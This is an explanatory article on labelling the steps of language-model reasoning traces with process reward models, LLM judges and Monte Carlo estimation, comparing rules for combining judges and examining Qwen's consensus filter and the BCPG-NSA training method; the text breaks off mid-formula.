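# Labelling reasoning steps by agreement between language models and process reward models, and what it costs

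## Reasoning steps, automatic judges and rules for combining them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working, the series of steps from question to answer, a reasoning trace. A trace for a grade-school word problem may have five steps, but competition mathematics takes far more. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,920 traces that one open model wrote for AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The traces contained 295,453 steps, or about 154 each.

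A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise check model-written solutions whose final answers were right. The mathematicians found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest, Olympiad-level problems. Developers therefore want each step labelled correct or incorrect. People can do this, but slowly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of human work for 1,860 steps, or about sixteen minutes a step.

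So most projects turn to automatic judges. Each kind of judge makes its own mistakes, and projects often run two or more and trust a label only where the judges agree. How much this helps depends on how the judges err and on the rule for combining their labels. Before any of this, a project has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A step is one segment of a trace, the unit that gets a label. *TRACES* (2026) lists four families of methods for dividing traces into steps and finds no consensus on what a step is. Most projects cut at every blank line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI could easily cut at line breaks in *Let's Verify Step by Step* because they had first fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. Models without this fine-tuning place blank lines unevenly. Some put one before and after every equation,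 as *StepWiser* (2025) illustrates, which makes the equation a separate step with too little in it for a judge to assess. Others run several moves together in one long paragraph.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports a direct test of blank lines as step boundaries. Three language models voted on whether the reasoning changed direction at 200 blank lines in each of two datasets, and at comparison points inside steps. They found a change at 33.5% and 28.0% of the blank lines, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of the points inside steps. The main error in splitting at blank lines is therefore splitting too often, since steps rarely contain a change of direction but about two-thirds of blank lines separate text that belongs together.

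A language model can split the text into steps instead. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues deleted all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, insert new ones. The model altered the wording of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped those whose final answer had changed. Those solutions were short, though. Wang and colleagues warn that on long traces a language model splits the text differently from run to run and may rewrite it. They split at blank lines instead, but only at those that follow the end of a sentence. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, prefer a dedicated segmentation model, SaT, which finds boundaries by meaning and leaves the text unchanged. They adjust its threshold until the number of steps falls in a reasonable range. Even a list of transition words does fairly well if it is tailored to the model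 that wrote the trace. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), 91.5% of the segments from such a list matched GPT-5 Mini's, and nearly all the rest merged separate steps.

Splitting reasoning into smaller steps means paying for more labels. It also changes every per-step error rate, so figures from projects that split reasoning differently are hard to compare.

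### What the labels are for

The oldest use is to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. It usually does this in one forward pass, reading the whole solution once and writing no commentary. A developer can then sample many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the best scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together and treated the product as the probability that every step was correct. A threshold converts scores into labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, the first step with a score below 0.5 counts as the error.

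Step labels are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every token of a failed solution gets the same penalty, including the tokens of correct steps. Step labels let training treat correct steps differently from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues multiply the penalty on correct steps in a failed solution by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A coefficient of 1 leaves the penalty unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative value turns it into a reward.

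Benchmarks also need step labels, as an answer key for testing the judges. These labels have to be more accurate than any the judges can produce, so benchmark builders still pay people to label the steps.

### Four sources of labels and how each one errs

The first large set of human labels was PRM800K, which OpenAI released with the work of Lightman and colleagues in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase of the project they stopped at the first negative one. To join that phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, which leaves room for error. Experts also disagree about hard problems, so human labelling at this level already relies on an agreement rule that discards many solutions. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three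 experts and added more, up to five, until three agreed on the result. They discarded the solutions that never reached such agreement, about 30% of the total. Among the faulty solutions they kept for the hardest problems, the first three experts had agreed only 47.8% of the time.

Monte Carlo estimation labels reasoning steps without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that later work copied. A model called the completer finishes a solution *N* times from a given step, and *M* is the number of attempts that reach the known right answer. The step's soft label is the fraction *M*/*N*, and its hard label is 1 if *M* is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The team used *N* = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions. When they checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, the hard labels were right 86% of the time at *N* = 4 and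 became less accurate as *N* grew.

That fall occurs because the completer can repair a mistake. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a trace in which the sixth step is plainly wrong and the completer still reaches the right answer. Suppose it manages such a repair one time in ten. Then the probability of at least one success is 34% with four attempts and 57% with eight, and one success is enough for the wrong step to be labelled correct, which is a false accept. The opposite error happens on hard problems, where the completer may fail all *N* times from a correct step. Both errors arise because the method measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a step, which is only a proxy for whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons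 of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, traced the weak performance of PRMs trained on such labels to this noise.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to say whether each step is correct. Its most common fault is leniency. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, describe a step that simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, when the result should be *x* + 59. The judge, Qwen3-8B, restated the arithmetic without redoing it and accepted the step. Pandit and colleagues ranked judges on Olympiad-level proofs and found that the weaker ones accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. Judges can also be too strict. Zhou and colleagues found some that treated matters of style as errors, and *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that models that judged standard solutions of linear equations well often misjudged valid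 but unusual ones.

Some of an LLM judge's apparent error comes from the question it is given. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs its judge to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if the step is true. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents, human auditors agreed with the LLM judge on 84% of steps. In a second audit, by a stronger model, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.12 for plain reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether the text added anything useful.

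A trained PRM can also serve as a judge, but it is hard to predict whether it will accept too many steps or too few. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested several PRMs on long traces. They measured precision, the share of accepted steps that are correct, and recall, the share of correct steps that are accepted. A PRM that they trained on the Math-Shepherd data had a recall of 99% and a precision of 61%, so it accepted almost every step. The publicly released Math-Shepherd PRM had a recall of 38% and a precision of 86%. PRMs also generalise poorly. Pandit and colleagues found that the best open PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on their own harder problems.

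### First errors and later repairs

A solution can have either a first-error label, which identifies the first wrong step or indicates that there is none, or a separate label on every step. Zheng and colleagues chose first-error labels because it is debatable whether steps after an error are correct. If a solution finds *x* = 2 where it should have found *x* = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. First-error labels lose little information about short solutions, since a model that has gone wrong generally stays wrong.

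In long traces, recent reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, or drop the whole approach and try another. A first-error label either marks every step after the mistake as wrong or leaves those steps unlabelled, so it misses the correction either way. *Beyond the First Error* therefore adds instructions for the judge to mark a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts afresh without error.

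The same work also reports results for PRMs whose training data contained no such repairs. All the test solutions ended in the right answer, but half contained no errors and half contained an error that was then corrected. The best of three PRMs recognised 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but 88% of the self-corrected ones. The released Math-Shepherd PRM recognised 79% and 27%. Self-correction also makes Monte Carlo labels less accurate, because a completer that often corrects itself will reach the right answer from more wrong steps.

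Two judges that use the same format can still disagree without either being wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier whose training labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. The two conventions therefore label a true but unjustified step differently. The LeanPRM team suspects that this explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but has not tested this directly. An agreement rule does not distinguish differences in convention from errors, so it is worth aligning the definitions before comparing the judges.

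### How ProcessBench scores a judge

ProcessBench is the usual benchmark for judges of single steps. It contains 3,400 solutions in which people have labelled the first wrong step, if there is one. A judge must either identify that step or declare the solution free of error. On a solution with an error, it gets credit only for the exact step. The score, ProcessBench F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

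Take a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K. On the grade-school part of the benchmark it located the error in 53.1% of faulty solutions and passed 95.3% of sound ones. Its F1 is

2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2.

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean sits closer to the weaker figure, which suits the purpose, because a judge that accepts everything scores 100% on sound solutions, 0% on faulty ones and an F1 of zero. (The name is unfortunate. F1 normally combines precision and recall, and Pandit and colleagues call this version Balanced F1 to keep the two apart.)

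A model's score depends on how the prompt asks for the label. Pandit and colleagues compared a prompt that asks for the first error with one that asks for a verdict on every step, and read off the first error from those verdicts. Stronger models tended to gain from the second prompt, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8 on their benchmark but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

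### Rules for combining judges

Suppose two judges each accept or reject every step. The *intersection rule* labels a step correct only if both judges accept it. Yang and colleagues use this rule with an LLM judge and a PRM. The *union rule* labels a step correct if at least one judge accepts it. A *majority vote* uses the label that more than half of the judges give, so it needs at least three judges to settle a disagreement. A *consensus filter* keeps the examples on which the judges agree and discards the others. It can also be applied to whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and an LLM judge place the error at the same step.

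An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Of 100 steps, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Judge A accepts 90% of the correct steps and 30% of the wrong ones. Judge B is stricter and accepts 80% and 20%. Assume that their errors are independent, so a mistake by A on a step makes a mistake by B neither more nor less likely. Both then accept 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the correct steps (43.2 steps) and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the wrong ones (2.4 steps). The majority vote in the last row adds a judge C, also independent, who accepts 85% and 25%.

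| Rule | Correct steps accepted (of 60) | Wrong steps accepted (of 40) | Precision | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 54 | 12 | 82% | 82 of 100 |
| B alone | 48 | 8 | 86% | 80 of 100 |
| Intersection | 43.2 | 2.4 | 95% | 80.8 of 100 |
| Union | 58.8 | 17.6 | 77% | 81.2 of 100 |
| Consensus filter | 43.2 | 2.4 | 95% | 65.6 of 69.2 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 56.5 | 6.2 | 90% | 90.3 of 100 |

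Intersection raises precision from 82% to 95%, but it gets slightly fewer labels right than A does alone. With two judges and a label on every step, the rule mostly replaces false accepts with false rejects. False accepts fall from 12 to 2.4, while the number of correct steps rejected rises from 6 to 16.8, which is 31% of the 54.4 rejected steps.

The filter raises label accuracy to 95% by leaving unlabelled the 30.8 steps on which A and B disagree. About half of those steps are correct. The disputed steps are also likely to be harder, so the remaining data are cleaner but also easier than the original data. Majority voting has the best results in the table, but it requires a third judge, and all of these gains shrink when judges make the same mistakes.

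Majority voting also depends on each judge being right more often than not. If three independent judges each catch 40% of wrong steps, a majority catches only 35%, whereas rejecting a step on any one objection catches 78%. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In the *Reasoning Jury* experiments, jurors list the defective steps in a long trace and seldom pick exactly the same ones. A majority vote over their lists caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Pooling all the lists did much better and captured most of the benefit of having several jurors. *Reasoning Jury* calls this pooling a union because it joins the lists of defects, but in terms of acceptance it is the intersection rule, because a step passes only if no juror objects.

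### Which mistake costs more

In the reinforcement learning scheme of Yang and colleagues, accepting a wrong step is worse than missing a correct one. A missed correct step gets the same penalty it would have got without labels, whereas an accepted wrong step gets a lighter penalty or even a reward, and the model learns to repeat it. Intersection therefore suits this scheme well, and it also suits anyone who collects accepted steps as examples to imitate and has plenty to choose from.

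Training a PRM is different because the PRM learns from rejected steps as well as accepted ones. If 31% of the rejected steps were sound, the PRM would learn to reject too many sound steps. The consensus filter looks like the better choice there, provided that generating solutions takes little compute. In a benchmark, a false accept corrupts the answer key, but the filter makes the test easier by dropping the cases on which the judges disagreed.

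Rejecting a correct step may matter little if the rejection only triggers another attempt. In *Reasoning Jury*, a model retried 877 traces that the jury had flagged, with access to the jury's diagnosis. The retries corrected 181 of the 372 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, and turned 18 of the 505 correct traces wrong.

Rejecting correct steps becomes a worse error than accepting wrong ones when good data is scarce, or when one rejection discards a whole solution. A search that prunes a partial solution at the first rejection can cut off the only path to the answer. Longer solutions are also more likely to be rejected. Suppose all ten steps of a solution are correct, and the errors of the two judges from the example are also independent from step to step. Judge A alone then passes the whole solution 35% of the time, the union rule passes it 82% of the time, and the intersection rule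 passes it less than 4% of the time. A developer who wants complete, verified solutions to hard problems would therefore lose almost all the correct ones under intersection.

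## How Qwen checked Monte Carlo labels with a language model

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team applied their consensus filter to 860,000 solutions. They labelled each solution both by Monte Carlo estimation and with an LLM judge, and kept those on which the two agreed. They turned to the filter after their first PRMs, trained on Monte Carlo labels alone, had a ProcessBench F1 of only 40.2, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K, a much smaller set of human labels.

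### Eventual success is different from correctness

Zhang and colleagues blame the low score on Monte Carlo estimation measuring a step's chance of eventual success rather than its correctness. They call a model that predicts this chance a value model. A PRM is meant to judge whether the step is correct, which does not depend on who finishes the solution.

An invented example shows how the two quantities can differ. Suppose a problem asks for the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. A solution begins by giving half the perimeter as 22, when it is really 21. The completer recalculates it as 21 and reaches the right area, 84, so the wrong step gets a hard label of "correct".

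The opposite error, labelling a correct step "wrong", can occur on a harder problem, such as finding the smallest positive whole numbers *x* and *y* for which *x*² − 61*y*² = 1. Suppose a solution begins by correctly proposing the standard method, which is to compute them from the continued fraction of √61. The answer is *x* = 1,766,319,049 and *y* = 226,153,980, and a single arithmetic slip ruins an attempt. If the completer succeeds one time in ten, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight attempts fail and the correct step gets the label "wrong".

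Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both errors. They ran Monte Carlo estimation on the ProcessBench solutions, with four small open models as completers, and compared the results with the human labels. They also estimated how often each completer could solve each problem from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could repair mistakes. With a Llama completer, these late labels were spread more evenly. A stronger completer therefore only partly solves the problem, because it finishes more of the correct solutions but also repairs more of the wrong ones.

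Requiring more completions to succeed before a step counts as correct does not help either. Zhang and colleagues found that F1 fell from 40.2 when one success in eight was enough to 29.5 when all eight had to succeed. A stricter threshold catches more mistakes that some completions repair, but it also rejects more correct steps on hard problems.

A later paper, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), uses a language model to check whether a successful completion reached the answer by revising or contradicting the step under test. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This would correct the label in the triangle example, but it would not change the label in the continued fraction example, because no completion succeeded there.

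### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion parameters, as a second judge. They told it to check each solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error, so its output was the position of that error. The Monte Carlo labels had the same form, because the team dropped every step after the first one from which all eight completions failed. The filter therefore only had to compare the two positions.

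About 40% of the solutions passed. The team then trained a PRM on each set of labels and tested each one in two ways. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the final answers when a PRM picks one solution out of eight.

| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
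| Both, after the consensus filter | 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on filtered labels scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels and within 0.2 points of the one trained on the judge's labels. The PRM trained on human labels did much better than all three, with less data. Although the human labels covered only one dataset of competition problems, that PRM also had the best F1 on the harder, Olympiad-level problems.

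Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty suggests that combining the two automatic sources of labels could help. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0, against 60.9 for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. On OlympiadBench problems, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.4 and the judge's PRM 39.4. The Monte Carlo PRM passed only 41.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if its training labels marked correct steps on hard problems as wrong. The judge's PRM passed 97.1% of them but located only 24.7% of the errors. Since one source is too strict on hard problems and the other too lenient, they should rarely make the same mistake on the same solution.

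### The larger run, and why hard labels won

The team repeated the experiment with 3 million solutions, and the filter kept 1.5 million of them. This time they compared hard labels with soft ones, which record the share of the eight completions that succeeded.

Without the filter, soft and hard labels both gave an F1 of 40.2. The smaller run had reached 40.1, so more than tripling the Monte Carlo data raised F1 by only 0.1 points. With the filter, soft labels gave 49.3 and hard labels 66.5.

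Zhang and colleagues think that noise had hidden the difference between hard and soft labels. The continued-fraction example shows how this could happen. Suppose two of the eight completions succeed, so the correct first step has a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25. If the judge agrees with the Monte Carlo labels about the whole solution, the solution stays in the data. The hard label is then right, but a PRM trained on the soft label learns to score a correct step as if it were probably wrong. The filter removes many solutions with wrong hard labels, but it doesn't change the soft labels in the solutions it keeps.

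The fractions are also imprecise. When the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from eight completions has a standard deviation of about 0.18. More completions would reduce this but take more compute, and some would still succeed by repairing an earlier mistake.

Qwen released two PRMs trained with hard labels and the consensus filter. The 7B model has an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72B model has 78.3. The judge that helped label their training data scores 61.2 when used to find the errors directly, although it is ten times the size of the 7B PRM. Later projects have used the 7B PRM as a judge.

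### Why best-of-N selection hid the differences

Earlier work had mostly tested PRMs by best-of-*N* selection, in which the PRM picks one of *N* solutions and only the final answer counts. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven mathematical benchmarks with eight solutions per problem. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, as Lightman and colleagues had done.

By this measure the four PRMs in the table are within one percentage point of each other, and the one trained on human labels comes last. All four do worse than simply taking the most common of the eight answers, which uses no PRM and is right 66.2% of the time.

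The test doesn't penalize wrong steps in a solution that reaches the right answer. The team checked by hand a sample of right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that wrote the candidates. They found a wrong step in 5.1% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 43.4% of those to the hardest set. A PRM that detects the wrong step gives the solution a low score and may then pick another solution whose answer is wrong. The test can therefore rate it below a PRM that misses the wrong step.

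ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, the judge's PRM in 26.2% and the Monte Carlo PRM in 22.2%. Their order in the best-of-8 test was the reverse. This pattern did not hold for a PRM that the team trained on the older Math-Shepherd data, which came last on both tests, with 3.8% on these solutions and 64.3% on best-of-8.

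Best-of-*N* also happens to reward what Monte Carlo labels measure. At the last step of a solution there is nothing left to complete, so the label simply records whether the final answer is right. A PRM trained on these labels gets direct practice at recognising right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how the step scores combine into one score for the solution:

| Source of labels | Lowest step score | Product of step scores | Last step score |
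|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation (860,000) | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LLM judge (860,000) | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

The Monte Carlo PRM ranks first, and even beats choosing the most common answer, when each solution is judged by its last step's score, but it ranks last when each is judged by its lowest step score, which lets one bad step give the whole solution a low score. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the labels depending on which score they used.

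Some public PRMs seem to have become answer checkers in this way. For four of the eleven that the team examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, compared with about 18% for the two released Qwen models. A low percentage doesn't mean that a PRM is good, though, since the one trained on Math-Shepherd data had 9.8% and was very poor at finding errors.

Someone who only wants right answers may still reasonably use best-of-*N*, but the released models bring modest gains there. The 7B model reaches 67.6% and the 72B model 69.3%. A perfect selector would reach 74.7%, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the eight solutions. With 64 solutions per problem on a different mix of benchmarks, the 7B model got 56.1%, slightly less than the 56.3% from choosing the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that value estimates may suit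 step-by-step search better than correctness scores, because search depends on finding partial solutions that are likely to lead to a right answer.

### What the filter adds to the judge

The filter clearly improved on Monte Carlo labels in both runs. The evidence that it improves on the judge is much weaker, because the only direct comparison is in the smaller run, where the filtered data scored 46.3 and the judge's labels scored 46.5.

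Zhang and colleagues count this as a gain in data efficiency, since the filtered set is less than half the size. But both methods have to label all 860,000 solutions before the filter can discard any, so only training takes less compute, and labelling takes more than it would with the judge alone. A useful control would be to train a PRM on a random 40% of the solutions with the judge's labels. If it also scored about 46, the filter's selection would be no better than a random one.

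The jump to 66.5 in the larger run is more impressive, but there is no PRM trained on the judge's labels alone to compare it with. Perhaps such a PRM would have gained just as much from 3 million solutions. Ding and colleagues are sceptical of methods that use a large judge. They see them as essentially distillation, in which a small PRM learns a large model's ability to find errors.

The released 7B model scores twelve points higher than its judge, which counts against the simplest version of this view. The filter may throw out many of the judge's mistakes, so that the PRM learns from labels that are better than the judge's average. Training on so many examples may also smooth out the judge's mistakes without any help from Monte Carlo estimation. A judge-only PRM at the larger size would help tell these explanations apart.

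Agreement may also favour solutions to easy problems. Ding and colleagues found that correct Monte Carlo labels came mainly from problems that the completer usually solved. A solution passes the filter only if its Monte Carlo label matches the judge's, so the surviving data probably lean towards these problems. The released 7B model shows no obvious damage from this. Its F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench is 67.5 and 66.3, compared with 50.7 and 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. A more balanced selection might still have produced a better model. Counting the surviving solutions at each level of difficulty would show how strongly the data lean towards easy problems.

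The filter also depends on the two sources agreeing fairly often, and in some domains they do not. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) labelled about 290,000 solutions to questions about images. Their judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, found a wrong step in 77% of the solutions. On the incorrect solutions, its labels agreed with Monte Carlo labels only about 20% of the time.

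A consensus filter would have discarded roughly four out of five solutions with an error. Even if it had kept every error-free solution, the share of solutions with an error would have fallen from 77% to about 40%. Ong and colleagues used the judge's labels alone and got a better PRM than with Monte Carlo labels at every threshold they tried. When the two methods agree so rarely, using the better one alone looks wiser than keeping only the solutions on which they agree.

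### GenPRM and a vision-language variant

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter form of the filter. Its Monte Carlo stage runs between 32 and 128 completions per step, with the most for problems that the model rarely solves. It accepts a step if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5, so the step counts as wrong, although an ordinary hard label would accept it. This rule catches some of the mistakes that a completer can repair, because such mistakes usually still lower the chance of success.

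The judge is QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Qwen. It writes an analysis of each step and a short program to check it, receives the program's output, and then identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. If the two sets of labels differ on even one step, the filter discards the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

A 7B PRM trained on these examples, whose problems all came from a single dataset, reached a ProcessBench F1 of 75.2, slightly above Qwen's released 7B model. The filter does not explain all of this result, because GenPRM also writes out an analysis and runs code before it scores a step, and a PRM trained on the same filtered examples without this written reasoning scored 60.0. Replacing the ratio rule with ordinary hard labels had a smaller effect, lowering F1 from 75.2 to 73.2. None of these comparisons removes the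 filter, so its own contribution is unknown.

In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) instead label steps using both a language model's ratings and the solution's final answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each step of a solution to a question about an image as good, neutral or bad, where neutral means relevant but with minor flaws or gaps. They always label good steps correct and bad steps wrong, and label neutral steps correct only if the final answer is right.

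The rule uses the final answer as an easy second check in doubtful cases. This is plausible, since a small gap is more likely to be harmless in a solution that reaches the right answer. But the rule is lenient when the answer is right, and right answers can be a poor guide to the steps behind them. On the hardest mathematical problems, Zhang and colleagues found flaws in 43.4% of solutions with right answers.

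Chen and colleagues also made Monte Carlo labels, with 16 completions per step, but did not use them to check the judge. They produced 100,000 examples with each method and trained one PRM on all 200,000. On unseen questions, the PRM matched 87.3% of the step labels. Those labels came from the same automatic process as the training labels, so the result shows that a PRM can learn to reproduce such labels, but not how often they are correct.

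## Requiring a language model and a process reward model to agree

Qwen's filter discards a whole solution when its two sources of labels disagree. In May 2025, Yang and colleagues at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead required agreement on single steps, and only in solutions with wrong final answers. They had a language model and a PRM label every step of these solutions, and accepted a step only if both judges did. Accepted steps then received a smaller penalty in training than the rest. They named the method Behavior Constrained Policy Gradient with Negative Sample Augmentation (BCPG-NSA), where a negative sample is a solution with a wrong final answer. They also trained the same model on each judge's labels alone, so the effect of adding the second judge can be measured.

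### Good steps in failed solutions

The method assumes that a long solution can contain sound steps even when its answer is wrong, and that penalising those steps is harmful. Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model can learn anything from wrong solutions. They took 19,000 right and 19,000 wrong solutions to the same problems from an open dataset of traces by DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base to imitate one set or the other. The model that imitated right solutions scored 52.75% on AIME 2024 and 39.42% on AIME 2025. The model that imitated only wrong ones still scored 41.67% and 34.00%, far above the 10.00% and 13.33% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size.

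Much of that gain may come from the style of the traces. R1 reasons far better than the model trained on its traces, and even its failed traces contain examples of checking a result or changing approach. In the main experiment, the model learns from its own solutions rather than a stronger model's. Fine-tuning it on only the correct solutions lowered its AIME 2024 score from 70.58% to 62.92%, though its AIME 2025 score rose by about a point.

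Later work gives the premise some support. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trains with two kinds of wrong solution, sorted by hand, as negative examples and compares the results. Adding one nearly correct solution per problem, with a largely valid derivation and a local mistake, raised the two overall measures by 2.02 and 3.92 points. Adding a clearly invalid one lowered them by 0.52 and 4.03 points. The content of a failed solution therefore matters, although the comparison selected whole solutions rather than individual steps and used a single random seed.

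### Two judges with different information

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, wrote 32 solutions to each question, with a limit of 22,000 tokens per solution. The team left out multiple-choice and true/false questions, where a lucky guess can hide bad reasoning, and questions that the model got right in all 32 attempts or in none. This left 2,069 questions and 66,208 solutions, of which 14,896 were wrong. The segmentation model SaT split the wrong solutions into steps. These solutions contain about 118 million tokens, or about 7,900 each.

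The LLM judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its extended-thinking mode. Its prompt contains the problem, the solution divided into steps, and a reference answer. Claude first extracts the short final answer from the reference, then labels each step 1 or 0 with a brief reason. A step with an explicit error, such as a miscalculation or a misreading of the problem, gets a 0. Two further rules, much like those in *Beyond the First Error*, cover steps that follow an earlier error but contain no new one. *Error propagation* gives a 0 to a step that builds on the mistake, and *error termination* gives a 1 to a step that corrects it or starts a new, correct approach.

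The prompt is clearer here than the accompanying formal definitions. The definition of error propagation joins its two conditions with "or", so taken literally it would reject every step after a wrong one, including the corrections that the other rule accepts.

The second judge was Qwen's 7B PRM, itself a product of the consensus filter. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and Yang and colleagues counted a score above 0.6 as acceptance. Write *L*ₖ = 1 if Claude accepts step *k* and 0 if it does not, and *σ*ₖ for the PRM's score. Then

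*P*ₖ = 1 if *σ*ₖ > 0.6, and 0 otherwise

*A*ₖ = *L*ₖ ∧ *P*ₖ

where *A*ₖ is the final label and ∧ means "and". This is the intersection rule in symbols.

Claude has the reference answer and the whole solution, so it can tell that a trace has gone wrong even where the faulty step looks plausible. The PRM has only the problem and the steps so far. This difference makes the two judges less likely to share some mistakes, but it can also lead them to disagree for reasons that have little to do with how accurate either one is.

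### A solution that finds the answer and loses it

Yang and colleagues illustrate the labels with an easy problem, finding the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The first multiple is 105, the last is 196, and there are 14 of them, so the sum is 14/2 × (105 + 196) = 7 × 301 = 2,107. The model's solution has 15 steps, and the first six are as follows.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
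| 1 | Finds the first term, the last term and the number of terms | Correct |
| 2 | Adds 105 and 196 to get 299, so the sum comes to 7 × 299 = 2,093 | Wrong |
| 3 | Notices a conflicting result, then repeats the formula with 299 | Wrong |
| 4 | Adds the 14 terms one at a time and gets 2,107 | Correct |
| 5 | Confirms 2,107 as 2,842 − 735 and looks for the cause of the conflict | Correct |
| 6 | Goes back to 299 and 2,093 | Wrong |

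Steps 7 to 14 build on false premises, and the solution ends with a wrong answer. Step 3 falls under error propagation because it reuses the bad addition from step 2. Step 4 falls under error termination because it avoids the bad addition by adding the terms one by one. The model reached the right answer twice but dropped it because it relied on the formula over its own check.

A first-error label would stop at step 2 and give steps 4 and 5 no credit. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a rule of this kind. An LLM judge compares a wrong solution with a reference solution, finds the first error and scores the wrong solution by the share of steps before it. The solution above has its first error in the second of 15 steps, so it would score 1/15, the same as a 15-step solution that made a mistake in step 2 and never found the right sum.

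Some of the labels are debatable. In step 5 the model writes that it may have the wrong number of terms, although 14 is correct. Claude accepted the step because it confirms 2,107, which is reasonable if a mistaken doubt does not count as an error. Yang and colleagues print Claude's reasons for this solution but no PRM scores, so the example shows how the two rules work but not whether the PRM agreed.

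### How the labels change the penalty

BCPG-NSA is an *offline* method: the model writes all its solutions once, and training then goes through them repeatedly, in this case eight times. Let *r* be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let *m* be the average of *r* over the 32 solutions to the same question. For a solution *y* with |*y*| tokens, training tries to increase

(1/|*y*|) × { Σⱼ *β*ⱼ (*r* − *m*) log π(*y*ⱼ) − (*τ*/2) × [log (π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))]² }

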